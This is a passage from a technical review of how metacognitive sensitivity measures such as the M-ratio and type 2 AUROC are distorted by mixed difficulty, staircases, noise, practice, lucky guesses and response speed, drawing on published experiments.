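A negative correlation between I and M would not necessarily weaken the link with brain structure either. Suppose inflation moved everyone halfway towards a common high score. The differences between people would shrink by half, but their relative distances would stay the same, and so would the correlation with S. Only the part of I that is unrelated to M can act as noise.

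That part is only noise if it is also unrelated to S. Suppose M and I are uncorrelated, with standard deviations across people of 5 and 3 units. If S correlates 0.4 with M and not with I, the observed correlation is 0.4 × 5 / √(5² + 3²) = 0.34, slightly weaker than the true 0.4. If S instead correlates 0.4 with I and not with M, the observed correlation is 0.4 × 3 / √(5² + 3²) = 0.21, and the staircase has created a correlation between brain structure and measured metacognition. This could happen if the brain region helped people notice which displays were easy or keep their attention steady.

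The original analysis partly checked for this by controlling for the average and standard deviation of each person's contrasts. Its correlations with brain structure remained significant, at 0.39 for grey matter (P = 0.036) and 0.74 for white matter. Variability alone also did not predict brain structure. This makes it less likely that differences in the staircases created the result. But variability accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in inflation between people. Two people with identical sequences of contrasts could still differ in how strongly their confidence followed contrast, and the check would not detect this.

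Low reliability also casts doubt on the correlations, with or without a staircase. In his comparison of 17 measures, Rahnev looked at how well 70 people's scores from one day matched their scores from another. With 400 trials per day, the reliability was 0.73 for the type 2 AUROC and 0.42 for the M-ratio. He suspects that the AUROC looks more reliable partly because it depends on d', which is fairly stable from day to day. In a staircase experiment everyone has a similar d', so the AUROC might be as unreliable as the M-ratio.

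At a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 with a perfectly measured brain feature would appear as 0.5 × √0.4 = 0.32. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 people, but detecting one of 0.32 takes about 76. Rahnev concludes that studies of brain structure may need very large samples.

Other brain research is mixed. Valk (2016) also found a link between metacognition of perception and the right prefrontal cortex in a large sample of healthy adults, but measured cortical thickness. *Empirical examination of the replicability of associations* describes earlier work on psychological scores in general, in which repeated subsamples were as likely to give negative as positive correlations with grey matter volume. It also warns against declaring a replication crisis on that basis, because the earlier studies used small samples and very specific methods. So the staircase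 probably did not create the 2010 correlations by itself, but whether it weakened them is still uncertain.

### Staircases since 2019

Researchers still use staircases, often for good reasons. Seow, Fleming and Hauser (2025), in *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, used one to hold accuracy near 71% in two tasks with 327 people. *Drops in confidence precede symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2026) describes a similar task on mobile phones, with 80 trials and a target of about 70%. Both studies focus on average confidence, which doesn't depend on how well the ratings separate right from wrong answers, so inflated sensitivity scores don't affect their main results. But the inflation does matter for the meta-d' and M-ratio estimates that Seow and colleagues also made.

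*Metacognitive Monitoring Predicts and Enhances Emotion Management Knowledge* (2026) justifies its staircase by saying that signal detection measures need constant difficulty. But a staircase keeps accuracy constant by changing the difficulty.

*Think twice* (2023) addresses the problem more directly. Participants rated their confidence twice for each answer, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings. They cite Rahnev and Fleming's result but argue that it doesn't affect the comparison, because both sets come from the same trials. Using the same trials does remove differences in the mixture of items, but inflation could still differ because the second rating might follow difficulty more closely than the first. If people used the extra time to consider how clear the display had been, their second ratings could score higher without any improvement in within-level sensitivity.

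Comparisons between groups are more vulnerable to this inflation. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos gives the example of patients whose concentration fluctuates more than that of healthy volunteers. The staircase would make larger adjustments for the patients, giving them a wider mix of easy and hard trials. This could inflate their scores more than the volunteers' scores, which might hide a real deficit.

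In his 2025 comparison, Rahnev tested how precisely each measure responds to a small change in the ratings. He chose two data sets with a single experimental condition for this test, one with 3,000 trials per person and one with 1,000, because mixing conditions can strongly affect the scores. To test the effect of task difficulty, he needed a range of difficulty levels, and one of the three data sets he used came from a staircase. He split its trials into an easier and a harder half, so each half's scores still came from mixed difficulty levels.

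## Why dividing by d' does not remove the effect

The M-ratio is meant to make people comparable when they differ in accuracy, but it doesn't correct for mixed difficulty. In the 55%/95% example, the rater who only sorts items by difficulty has a type 2 hit rate of 0.633 and a false alarm rate of 0.100. An ideal observer would need a d' of 2.45 to produce those rates, but the rater's d' is 1.35, so the M-ratio is 2.45 / 1.35 = 1.8. The rater can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either level, yet a ratio of 1.8 would usually be taken to mean that the rater has far more evidence available for confidence than for the answers.

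Dividing by d' doesn't remove the effect because d' depends only on the overall rates of right and wrong answers. Someone who gets 75% right on 1,000 similar items has the same d' as someone who gets 55% right on one half and 95% right on the other. The mixture raises meta-d' without changing d', so the ratio rises. In the zero-contrast example, where no high-confidence answer was wrong, meta-d' has no upper limit, because larger values always fit the counts better.

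The M-ratio can also rise for people who know nothing about an item's difficulty. This happens because evidence from a mixed pool doesn't follow the bell curves in the model, and because pooling makes noise in the confidence ratings look less important than it is.

### A mixture of levels is not a bell curve

In a mixed pool, the evidence from faulty outputs follows a blend of several bell curves. The curve for hard items is centred close to the criterion, and the curve for easy items is centred far from it. With equal numbers of both, the blend is wider and flatter than a bell curve.

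When easy and hard items are mixed, very strong evidence comes almost entirely from easy items, on which errors are rare. High-confidence answers are therefore right more often than a model with a single d' predicts, and the fitting procedure can match this higher accuracy only by raising meta-d'.

The earlier observer who uses only the evidence, with a d' of 0.25 on hard items and 3.29 on easy ones, shows the size of the effect. At either level alone the M-ratio is exactly 1. For the mixed pool, it depends on how far the evidence must lie from the criterion before the observer reports high confidence:

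| Distance at which high confidence starts | Type 2 false alarm rate | Type 2 hit rate | meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.64 | 1.22 |

If the model were correct for these data, all three rows would have the same meta-d'. Instead, an observer who rarely reports high confidence gets a higher M-ratio than one who often does, even though both have the same evidence. Pooling therefore also brings back some of the dependence on confidence bias that meta-d' is meant to remove.

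The shape of the mixture matters as well as its width. With a staircase, the blended evidence stays close to a bell curve, so the error from its shape should be small. A pool with equal numbers of very easy and very hard items departs much further from the model.

### Noise that affects only the confidence rating

Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev (2019), in *Sensory Noise Increases Metacognitive Efficiency*, describe the second reason. In their model, the answer depends on evidence that contains sensory noise. Confidence depends on a copy of the same evidence with metacognitive noise added. If μ is the distance between the two categories, s is the standard deviation of the sensory noise and m is that of the metacognitive noise, then

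d' = μ / s

meta-d' = μ / √(s² + m²)

M-ratio = meta-d' / d' = s / √(s² + m²).

The distance μ cancels out. If clearer stimuli only increase this distance, they raise d' and meta-d' in the same proportion and don't affect the M-ratio, which is what its designers wanted. But s doesn't cancel out. With μ = 1 and m = 0.3, doubling the sensory noise has this effect:

| Sensory noise s | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio |
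|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Doubling s halves d' but reduces meta-d' by less, because part of the noise in the ratings is metacognitive noise, which hasn't changed. The M-ratio (meta-d'/d') therefore goes up, even though the person does the task worse and gives less informative ratings.

Sensory noise in this model means variation in the evidence from one trial to the next. An analysis with a single d' doesn't separate variation due to the person from variation due to the items. If some items are clearer than others, the differences between them widen the pooled curves, and the analysis counts this as a larger s. If the centres of the curves for one category vary between items with a standard deviation of v, the pooled noise is about √(s² + v²), while m stays the same, so the M-ratio rises. This calculation treats each pooled curve as a wider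 bell curve and ignores the change in shape.

Without metacognitive noise, m is 0 and the formula gives an M-ratio of 1 for any s. So if a mixture raises the M-ratio by more than the change in shape can explain, metacognitive noise is a possible cause.

### Mixing three contrasts

Bang and colleagues tested this prediction in their third experiment, using data from a 2013 brain stimulation study by Rahnev and other colleagues. Twelve people each completed 4,200 trials over three days, judging whether a faint striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. After a practice day, the researchers chose a contrast for each person that should give about 80% correct answers. They then showed the pattern at 75%, 100% or 125% of that contrast, chosen at random on each trial, without telling participants that it varied.

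Participants gave the answer and the confidence rating with a single key press, choosing "certain" or "guess" for either direction. A certain answer won 2 points if it was right and lost 2 if it was wrong. A guess won 1 point if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. If p is the probability of being right, "certain" has an expected value of 4p − 2 and "guess" has an expected value of p, so "certain" is the better choice when p is above two thirds. The researchers explained this to all participants.

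When calculated separately for each contrast, the M-ratio changed little as d' rose, as intended. From the lowest contrast to the highest, average d' was 1.06, 1.93 and 3.21, and the M-ratio was 0.87, 0.84 and 0.81. This slight decline was not significant (P = 0.32), though twelve people are too few to rule out a real one. Rahnev also found only a small decline on easier items.

Bang and colleagues then scored the same trials in increasingly varied mixtures. The right-hand column of the table gives the d' each mixture should produce, calculated from the three average d' values and assuming a neutral criterion.

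| Trials scored together | Expected d' |
|---|---|
| Each contrast separately, then averaged | 2.07 |
| Neighbouring contrasts in pairs | 1.95 |
| All three contrasts | 1.88 |
| Lowest and highest contrasts only | 1.86 |

Each step towards a more varied mixture raised the M-ratio by about 0.048 (P = 0.00007 for the trend). The three steps together added about 0.14, enough to raise an average of 0.84 to about 0.98. By comparison, tripling d' by raising the contrast lowered the M-ratio by only 0.06.

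Pooled d' fell by 0.25 from the first row to the last, although the analyses largely reused the same answers. Bang and colleagues explain that this happens because d' doesn't rise in a straight line with accuracy. The three average d' values correspond to accuracies of about 70%, 83% and 95%. From 70% to 83%, d' rises by 0.87, but from 83% to 95% it rises by 1.28. Averaging the three d' values therefore gives extra weight to the easiest trials. Pooling the trials averages the accuracies first, to about 83%, and then converts that average to d'. This calculation predicts a fall of 0.21, close to the observed 0.25, so the participants' ability to see the tilt need not have changed.

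Because the same trials appear in several rows, Bang and colleagues also compared two conditions that shared no trials, the middle contrast and a mixture of the lowest and highest. Expected accuracy was almost the same, at 83% for the middle contrast and 82% for the mixture. The M-ratio was significantly higher for the mixture (P = 0.004), so the result didn't depend on reusing trials.

### How much of the rise comes from each source

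To distinguish the two explanations, Bang and colleagues fitted two models to each person's answers and ratings. Both models had separate curves for each contrast and could therefore reproduce the non-Gaussian shape of the pool, but only one included metacognitive noise.

The model without this noise produced a slope of 0.026 per step. By that estimate, fitting a single d' to a mixture produces more than half of the observed slope of 0.048, even with perfect confidence ratings. But this model's M-ratios were on average 0.22 higher than the real ones, and its slope was significantly too shallow (P = 0.0005).

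The model with metacognitive noise reproduced both the lower M-ratios and the steeper rise. Although it had five free parameters instead of four, it did better on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The average difference of 23.5 corresponds to a factor of about 130,000 in its favour. Three participants had M-ratios above 1 in at least one condition, which neither model can produce by itself. For these participants, the researchers gave both models extra noise that affected the answer but not the confidence rating. Excluding the three didn't change the results.

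The low M-ratios at every contrast are good evidence that something degraded the confidence ratings. The steeper slope is weaker evidence for metacognitive noise, because neither model let confidence depend directly on contrast. The highest contrast was two thirds higher than the lowest, so participants may have noticed the difference without being told. If they gave higher ratings to clearer patterns even when their answer was wrong, the M-ratio would also have risen more steeply than the noise-free model predicts.

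The short formula explains only a small part of the rise. A fall in d' from 2.07 to 1.82 corresponds to an increase of about 14% in s, which would raise an M-ratio of 0.84 only to 0.87. The fitted model matched the data better than this rough calculation because it didn't treat the pool as one wide bell curve, and it allowed sensory noise to change with contrast.

### Training lowered the M-ratio

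If more sensory noise raises the M-ratio, less noise should lower it. Bang and colleagues tested this by training people, since practice tends to make perception more consistent. In their first experiment, 12 people spent seven days deciding which of two brief displays contained a striped patch hidden in visual noise. A staircase adjusted how much of the patch was visible. Over the week, d' rose for the same middle range of visibility, and the M-ratio fell (P = 0.011). Neither changed significantly for patches in an untrained orientation or position.

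Each of these daily M-ratios comes from roughly 50 trials, because each person contributed four blocks of about 42 trials per day to the main analysis and only the middle 30% of the visibility values are kept. Rahnev found that with 50 trials, metacognitive scores from the odd and even trials correlated at only 0.42 on average. People whose d' rose most also had the largest falls in their M-ratio (r = −0.74), but this isn't independent support, because the M-ratio has d' in its denominator, and an error that makes d' too high also makes the M-ratio too low.

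The second experiment, run online, tested for the same effect over 97 trials. The 178 participants judged the tilt of a faint pattern in one task and a very small tilt in another. Bang and colleagues pooled everyone's answers to the first trial, then to the second, and so on, instead of scoring each person. In both tasks, d' rose over the session and the M-ratio fell. The fall was steeper in the task where people improved more.

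Each of these scores combined people of different ability, and the researchers had also used different stimulus strengths for different groups, so each score came from a mixture of difficulty levels. If the differences between people shrank as they got used to the task, the mixture would have narrowed, which would have lowered the M-ratio. A simulation in which people improved without any reduction in sensory noise produced no change in the M-ratio, but this doesn't rule out a narrower mixture.

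A further analysis of the first experiment in the training data is more useful for mixed pools. Bang and colleagues kept the people and the task the same and widened the range of visibility from the middle 30% of values to the middle 50%, 70% and 90%. This raised the M-ratio (P = 0.0004) but did not significantly change d' (P = 0.15).

### What metacognitive noise cannot explain

The results from the 2010 staircase experiment are harder to explain with metacognitive noise. Rahnev and Fleming give the noise only a minor role in that experiment because, in the noise model, pooling lowers both d' and meta-d', with d' falling more, which raises the M-ratio. The type 2 AUROC and phi should also fall, since they too measure how informative the ratings are. But in the staircase data, meta-d', the AUROC and phi all rose.

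The formula suggests that sensory noise contributed little even to the rise in M-ratio. If the M-ratio at a single contrast were 0.70, pooling would have to increase s by 87% to produce the staircase's rise of 0.178 through sensory noise alone. That increase would cut d' by almost half, but d' hardly changed. Most of the rise must therefore have come from higher meta-d', which increases when people give higher ratings to clearer displays.

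Bang and colleagues examined only the M-ratio and the difference meta-d' − d', both of which rose with mixing. Either score can rise because meta-d' goes up or because d' goes down, so these two scores alone can't distinguish difficulty tracking from metacognitive noise.

Bang and colleagues also don't believe that mixing contrasts changes a person's metacognitive ability. They distinguish that ability from how well the ratings predict accuracy in a particular set of trials. A mixture can make the ratings predict accuracy better than one would expect from d', even if the person's ability stays the same.

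### Other assumptions behind the M-ratio

Mixed difficulty is only one way to violate the model behind the M-ratio. Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2023), in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*, simulated ratings from six models of how people form confidence and checked whether the M-ratio changed with d', the criterion for the answer or the criteria for confidence. It was independent of all three in only one model, in which the evidence for confidence is a fresh sample from a bell curve with one end cut off, unrelated to the evidence for the answer. Bang and colleagues used a quite different model, in which confidence depends on a noisy copy of the evidence for the answer.

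In each of the other five models, the M-ratio depended on d' and the criteria for at least some parameter values. With parameter values taken from fits to real data, the correlations ranged from negligible to very large. A difference in M-ratio between an easy and a hard condition could therefore come from the difference in d' or in how participants used the rating scale, even if each condition contained only one difficulty level.

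M-ratios also depend on the assumption that evidence is Gaussian. Miyoshi, Sakamoto and Nishida (2022), in *On the assumptions behind metacognitive measurements*, compared the Gaussian distribution with a logistic one, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. They simulated observers who had logistic evidence, used all of it for their confidence ratings, and were right 69%, 77% or 89% of the time. A logistic version of the model correctly gave M-ratios of about 1. The usual Gaussian version gave 0.76, 0.78 and 0.84, so the observers appeared to lose 16% to 24% of their evidence when rating their confidence.

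Heavy tails and mixed difficulty bias the Gaussian estimate in opposite directions. With heavy tails, even very strong evidence points to the wrong category fairly often, so high ratings are less reliable than the Gaussian model predicts. In a mixed pool, strong evidence comes mostly from easy items, so high ratings are more reliable than predicted. The two errors could therefore cancel and give a person an M-ratio close to 1.

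Miyoshi and colleagues also fitted both versions to 105 sets of human data. Neither version fitted clearly better, but the average M-ratio was 0.95 with Gaussian evidence and 1.05 with logistic evidence. Among the 3,552 individual data sets in which both versions gave usable estimates, 399 had an M-ratio below 1 under the Gaussian version and above 1 under the logistic one. So for about one person in nine, the choice of version determined whether they seemed to have less or more evidence for their confidence than for their answer.

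The ranking of people was much more stable, with M-ratios from the two versions correlating at 0.94. But comparisons between people who judged different mixtures can still be misleading, since both versions assume a single d' for everything that goes into the score.

Miyoshi and colleagues looked for higher M-ratios in experiments that mixed difficulty levels and found no support for the effect. Their comparison is a weak test, however, because, as they acknowledge, the experiments also differed in many other ways. Rahnev and Fleming, like Bang and colleagues, compared different selections of trials from the same people in the same experiment, which removes most of those differences.

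Applying the same correction to a different measure does not help either. Rahnev built a version of the AUROC that divides the observed value by the one expected from the person's d' and criterion. For the rater who only sorts items by difficulty, this gives 0.767 / 0.713 = 1.08 when compared with an ideal observer using a fine-grained scale. The expected value comes from the same pooled d', so a rater without any within-level sensitivity again scores better than the ideal observer.

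Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default measure, because none of the other 16 clearly outperformed it. But he warns against automatically reading values below 1 as lost evidence or values above 1 as extra evidence. He also suspects that mixing conditions makes scores less consistent. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos had found correlations of only about 0.7 between M-ratios from two halves of the same data, with 400 to 600 trials. Many of those data sets combined several conditions. When Rahnev analysed one condition at a time, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.90 with just 100 trials. For experiments with several conditions, he recommends models that fit them all at once without treating them as one.

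## Variation nobody planned and other effects of the task

In the experiments so far, the researchers varied the difficulty themselves, by choosing several contrasts or by running a staircase. Rahnev and Fleming argue that inflation can occur even with a fixed stimulus, because people learn, tire and lose concentration, so the same display can be easier at one moment than at another. They think every experiment therefore probably contains at least a little inflation, and that people who improve faster or whose attention wanders more will show more of it.

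Rahnev and Fleming did not measure this effect, which requires confidence to change along with accuracy. A rater with no within-level sensitivity might get 80% right in the first half of a session and 70% in the second. If every early rating is higher than every late one, the AUROC for the whole session is 0.57. If confidence doesn't change, it is 0.50. If confidence rises so that every late rating is higher than every early one, it is 0.43.

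### Practice and fatigue

Practice can raise or lower the M-ratio. Combining early and late trials should raise it if people notice that the task is getting easier. But in Bang and colleagues' training experiments, practice lowered it, probably by reducing sensory noise.

People can also learn to give better confidence ratings. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) gave 29 people feedback on their ratings. The group's M-ratio rose, while that of a control group of 32 did not change significantly. The trained group also became much more confident, which could account for a small part of the rise. When Rahnev recoded ratings to imitate a more confident person, the M-ratio rose by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, though not significantly in any of his three data sets.

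Fatigue can make an unchanged task harder. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) describes an 18-minute task with ten blocks of 90 trials. From the first block to the last, d' fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes, compared with 0.40 in a group that received regular feedback. So accuracy can drift within a single session, but this would inflate measured metacognitive sensitivity only if confidence also fell.

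When performance declines over time, people may be growing more reluctant to report a target rather than losing sensitivity, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Rahnev found that shifts in this response criterion caused by rewards and expectations had no significant effect on any of his 17 measures. However, he had data from only ten people, and because he scored each condition separately, the result doesn't cover a criterion that shifts within one pool of trials.

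Fatigue also doesn't always affect performance. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people looking for undersea threats kept about the same sensitivity as their time awake increased. An automatic system marked possible targets in all the high-fatigue sessions, which may have helped people maintain their sensitivity.

### Lapses of attention

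A lapse can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the person notices it. For example, a rater might get 80% right when paying attention and give high ratings to 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.65. In a tenth of the trials, the rater's attention lapses and they guess between two options.

- If the rater notices every lapse and gives those answers a special lowest rating, the AUROC rises to 0.69.
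- If the rater notices none of them and gives high ratings as often as usual, regardless of whether the guess was right, the AUROC falls to 0.62.

People notice some changes in their attention. In *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention*, a cue that briefly drew attention to the right place improved performance and raised confidence, while metacognitive ability stayed largely stable. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* reports that people were less confident when they put less effort into comparing two options.

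But confidence doesn't always match changes in performance. In *The Influence of Endogenous and Exogenous Spatial Attention on Decision Confidence*, voluntary attention raised confidence more than performance, while involuntary attention did not. In *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence*, participants watched a rapid stream of items containing two targets. They were better at reporting the second target when it came immediately after the first, but their confidence didn't reflect this, so they were underconfident. A second experiment with 29 people, who rated only one target per trial, gave the same result.

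*Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition* found greater sensitivity on trials where people were more confident, and attributes this to people monitoring changes in their own sensitivity. But an ideal observer with constant sensitivity would show the same pattern, because strong evidence leads to both high confidence and correct answers. These experiments therefore don't show how much ordinary lapses inflate a score, although there is good evidence that people notice some changes in attention.

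### Items that differ among themselves

Faces, scenes and sentences vary in difficulty even when a researcher presents them all in the same way. Rahnev and Fleming point out that some faces are easier to recognise than others at any level of added noise. They expect such items to produce more inflation than striped patches or moving dots, which are nearly interchangeable. They didn't test this prediction, but it fits Zhou and colleagues' results with language models, whose certainty distinguished easy from hard questions much better than it distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question.

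Natural items should inflate the score by different amounts depending on why some of them are hard. *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* (Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung, 2017) compared two sources of difficulty. Twenty people judged whether eight coloured shapes were on average more red or more blue. The researchers made the task harder either by moving the average colour closer to purple or by making the eight colours more varied. They presented all four combinations in random order over 1,024 trials.

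Two of the combinations were of medium difficulty. People made errors on 14.9% of trials when the colours were similar but close to purple, and on 11.9% when the colours varied but their average was clearer. Yet they were less confident with the varied colours. When Boldt and colleagues scored the two conditions separately, confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in both.

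Combining just these two conditions would tend to lower the score, because people were more confident in the condition where they made slightly more errors. Adding the easiest and hardest combinations would tend to raise it, because confidence and accuracy were both high in the easiest and both low in the hardest. A set of natural items can contain both kinds of difference. For example, one AI output may be hard to judge because its only fault is minor, and another because it mixes strong and weak passages.

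### The order of easy and hard items

Researchers can present easy and hard items in separate blocks or mix them at random. When items are mixed, people can compare each one with those before it, so differences in difficulty should be more obvious. In a block of similar items, people may adjust their use of the scale and give high ratings to the better half of that block. This would lower the combined score, as in the earlier example of such a rater.

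If difficulty rises or falls gradually, confidence ratings may lag behind, because confidence carries over between trials. Ratings would then be too high as items get harder and too low as items get easier. They would therefore track difficulty less closely, which would reduce the inflation.

The evidence for these effects is indirect. Boldt and colleagues mixed all their conditions, as did Bang and colleagues when they compared three contrasts. Even the single-contrast trials that Rahnev and Fleming analysed came from a staircase, so none of these experiments compared mixed items with separate blocks.

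### Lucky guesses

In a multiple-choice test, people sometimes guess the right answer. If they know they are guessing, they will rightly give a low confidence rating, but the answer still counts as correct. This lowers measured metacognitive sensitivity, especially for people who know less, because they guess more often.

Consider someone who knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance G of guessing right. If this person gives high ratings to all known answers and low ratings to all guesses, then

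AUROC = 0.5 + 0.5 × K / [K + (1 − K)G].

| Share of answers known | Two options | Four options | No chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

All nine cases describe someone who can tell perfectly what they know from what they don't. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, looked for this effect in six mathematics experiments with New York school pupils and university students. In each experiment, 86 to 99 participants answered four-option questions and rated their confidence. Confidence tended to separate right from wrong answers better in participants who were better at mathematics, with rank correlations from 0.26 to 0.46.

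Lucky guesses could make weak students appear to have poor insight into their mistakes. When Vuorre and Metcalfe simulated students with equal insight and different amounts of knowledge, lucky guesses produced a relationship between knowledge and measured insight similar to the one in the real data. The real relationship was not significantly steeper than the simulated one in any of the six experiments, although one came close (P = 0.055).

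They then tested the explanation directly. One hundred people answered 120 general-knowledge questions, which were randomly assigned to require either typing the answer or choosing between two options.

| | Two options | Typed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72% | 41% |
| Equivalent AUROC | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The AUROCs in the table come from gamma correlations, which equal twice the AUROC minus 1. Confidence was much more informative for typed answers, even though people got far fewer of them right. Usually, easier tasks give higher scores. The correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was significantly stronger with two options than with typed answers, where it was not significant.

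The simulation assumes that people guess at random when they don't know the answer, which is probably too simple. Wrong options can be tempting, and the general-knowledge test took its wrong options from the most common wrong answers in earlier research. In the mathematics data, the weakest third of participants got 24.6% right at the lowest confidence rating, close to the 25% expected by chance. The strongest third got 40% right at that rating, so even their least confident answers were often more than guesses.

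When there are two options and the person knows half of the answers, the AUROC is 0.83, the same as in Rahnev and Fleming's example with zero and full contrast, because the counts are identical. Vuorre and Metcalfe consider this value too low because the person knows exactly when they are guessing, while Rahnev and Fleming consider it too high because the person can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

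### When one category varies more than the other

The standard model's assumption of equal spread is often wrong when the two categories are the presence and absence of something. In *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of making an animal hard to see in a rapid stream of pictures. They either partly scrambled the picture or used the attentional blink, in which people often miss a second target that appears about a quarter of a second after the first.

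The 35 participants each completed 576 trials and got about 70% right in both conditions. Their confidence was more informative in the blink condition (P = 0.036). The difference came mainly from trials on which they reported no animal (P = 0.046) and was not significant when they reported one.

Kellij and colleagues estimated the spreads from the confidence ratings. Evidence from scrambled animals varied about 15% more than evidence from pictures without an animal, while evidence from animals in the blink condition varied about 10% less. A calculation shows how large an effect this could have. With these spreads and 70% accuracy in both categories, an ideal observer would have the following AUROCs:

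| Answer | Scrambled pictures | Attentional blink |
|---|---|---|
| "No animal" | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| "Animal" | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The effects for the two answers nearly cancel out here, so whether the combined score goes up or down depends on where people set their criterion as well as on the unequal spread. In simulations based on the participants' average criteria, Kellij and colleagues found a clear difference for "no" answers and little for "yes" answers, as in the real data.

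The researchers acknowledge another explanation. They estimated the spreads from the same ratings they were trying to explain, and extra metacognitive noise for one of the two answers could produce the same pattern. Inflation from mixed difficulty is a less likely cause. They kept adjusting the scrambling to match accuracy between the conditions, and the resulting mix of difficulty should have raised the score for scrambled pictures, but the blink condition scored higher.

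### Speed and caution

People who answer quickly make some errors they could have avoided by waiting. These errors are easy to notice, because evidence that arrives after the answer often contradicts it. Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, therefore predicted that hasty people would have higher M-ratios, even if they were no better at judging their answers.

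In their model, a person making a decision gradually accumulates noisy evidence and answers when the total reaches one of two boundaries. More cautious people set the boundaries further apart. Evidence keeps accumulating after the answer, and confidence depends on the total at the time of the rating. Among 100 simulated people, those with wider boundaries had lower M-ratios (r = −0.55).

In a test of the prediction, 32 people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. A fifth of the dots moved together throughout the experiment, so the stimulus strength never changed. Participants were told to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others.

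| | Fast | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 650 ms | 832 ms |
| Right answers | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| d' | 1.47 | 1.66 |
| meta-d' | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| M-ratio | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Changing the instruction shifted the M-ratio by 0.23, more than the 0.178 that the staircase added in Rahnev and Fleming's analysis. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.43, but a second version with a finer confidence scale led to the same conclusion. Neither the change in d' nor the change in meta-d' was significant on its own.

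Desender and colleagues also analysed four data sets from a total of 430 people who had received no instructions about speed. More cautious people had lower M-ratios overall and in three of the data sets, with correlations of −0.41, −0.30 and −0.16. In the fourth, the correlation was 0.11 and not significant. These correlations don't prove that caution lowers the score, since people who are good at noticing errors might choose to be less cautious. It is also unclear which part of the ratio accounts for the lower scores. In the simulation, caution mainly raised d', but in the four data sets it was associated with a lower meta-d'.

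As an alternative, Desender and colleagues propose the v-ratio, which divides the rate at which useful evidence accumulates after the answer by the rate before it. The v-ratio didn't differ between the two instructions, but it requires precise timing of the confidence ratings, and in one of the four data sets it was higher for more cautious people.

### Confidence criteria that drift

A rater may require strong evidence for a rating of 4 on one item and weaker evidence on the next. Moving the criterion between items has the same effect as keeping it fixed and adding noise to the evidence behind the rating. In the earlier simulation by Maniscalco and Lau, such noise cut meta-d' almost in half.

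One of the models Rahnev tested describes metacognitive noise in this way, drawing new confidence criteria on every trial. He also measured how much errors in the ratings change the scores. In data from 70 people with 3,000 trials each, he selected a small share of the trials, lowered the rating by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if it was wrong. Changing 2% of the trials reduced meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98, and changing 6% reduced it to 0.72. Random drift would lower meta-d' less per trial, because some of its changes would improve the ratings.

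Slow drift in ratings also lowers the score. If a rater starts rating everything lower halfway through a session but stays just as accurate, combining the two halves has the same effect as combining code and contracts in the earlier example.

### How the effects combine

A normal-looking score can contain several of these effects. The rater who noticed every lapse of attention had an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.65. If the same rater also gave lower ratings to everything in the last tenth of the session, again with no change in accuracy, the score would fall back to 0.65 and neither distortion would be visible in it.

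Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. In Guggenmos's example, a varied staircase inflates the patients' scores. The patients might also answer more cautiously than healthy volunteers, which could lower their M-ratios again. Equal scores then wouldn't show that the groups have equal metacognitive ability, and correcting only for the staircase could make the patients' metacognition look worse than it is.

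| Source | How it affects the score | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Combines harder early trials with easier late ones | Up if confidence follows | Argued |
| Practice | Reduces sensory noise | M-ratio down | Measured, but the cause is uncertain |
| Fatigue | Lowers accuracy during the session | Up if confidence falls too, otherwise unchanged or down | Decline measured in some tasks, effect on the score argued |
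| Lapses of attention | Add trials with low accuracy | Up if noticed, down if not | Partial awareness measured, effect on the score argued |
| Natural items | Differ in difficulty | Usually up | Argued, with indirect support |
| Separate blocks or gradual changes in difficulty | Weaken the link between confidence and difficulty | Less inflation | Argued |
| Lucky guesses | Add right answers with low confidence | Down, most at low accuracy | Simulation and a direct experiment with 100 people |
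| Unequal spread of evidence | Changes how informative "yes" and "no" ratings are | Either way | One experiment with 35 people and a rival explanation |
| Answering quickly | Adds errors that are easy to notice | M-ratio up | Experiment with 32 people, mostly consistent correlations in 430 |
| Drifting confidence criteria | Add noise to the ratings | Down | Follows from the model, size in practice uncertain |

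## Whether recognising hard items counts as insight

The rater who only sorts items into easy and hard scored 0.767 on the pool that mixes items at 55% and 95% accuracy, but 0.5 within each difficulty level. Calling the difference "metacognitive inflation" treats 0.5 as the true score. Someone could object that knowing which items are hard is part of knowing one's limits, which a single-level score leaves out. Both scores are calculated correctly from the same ratings, so the dispute is about what a measure of metacognition should include.

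### The argument for a single difficulty level

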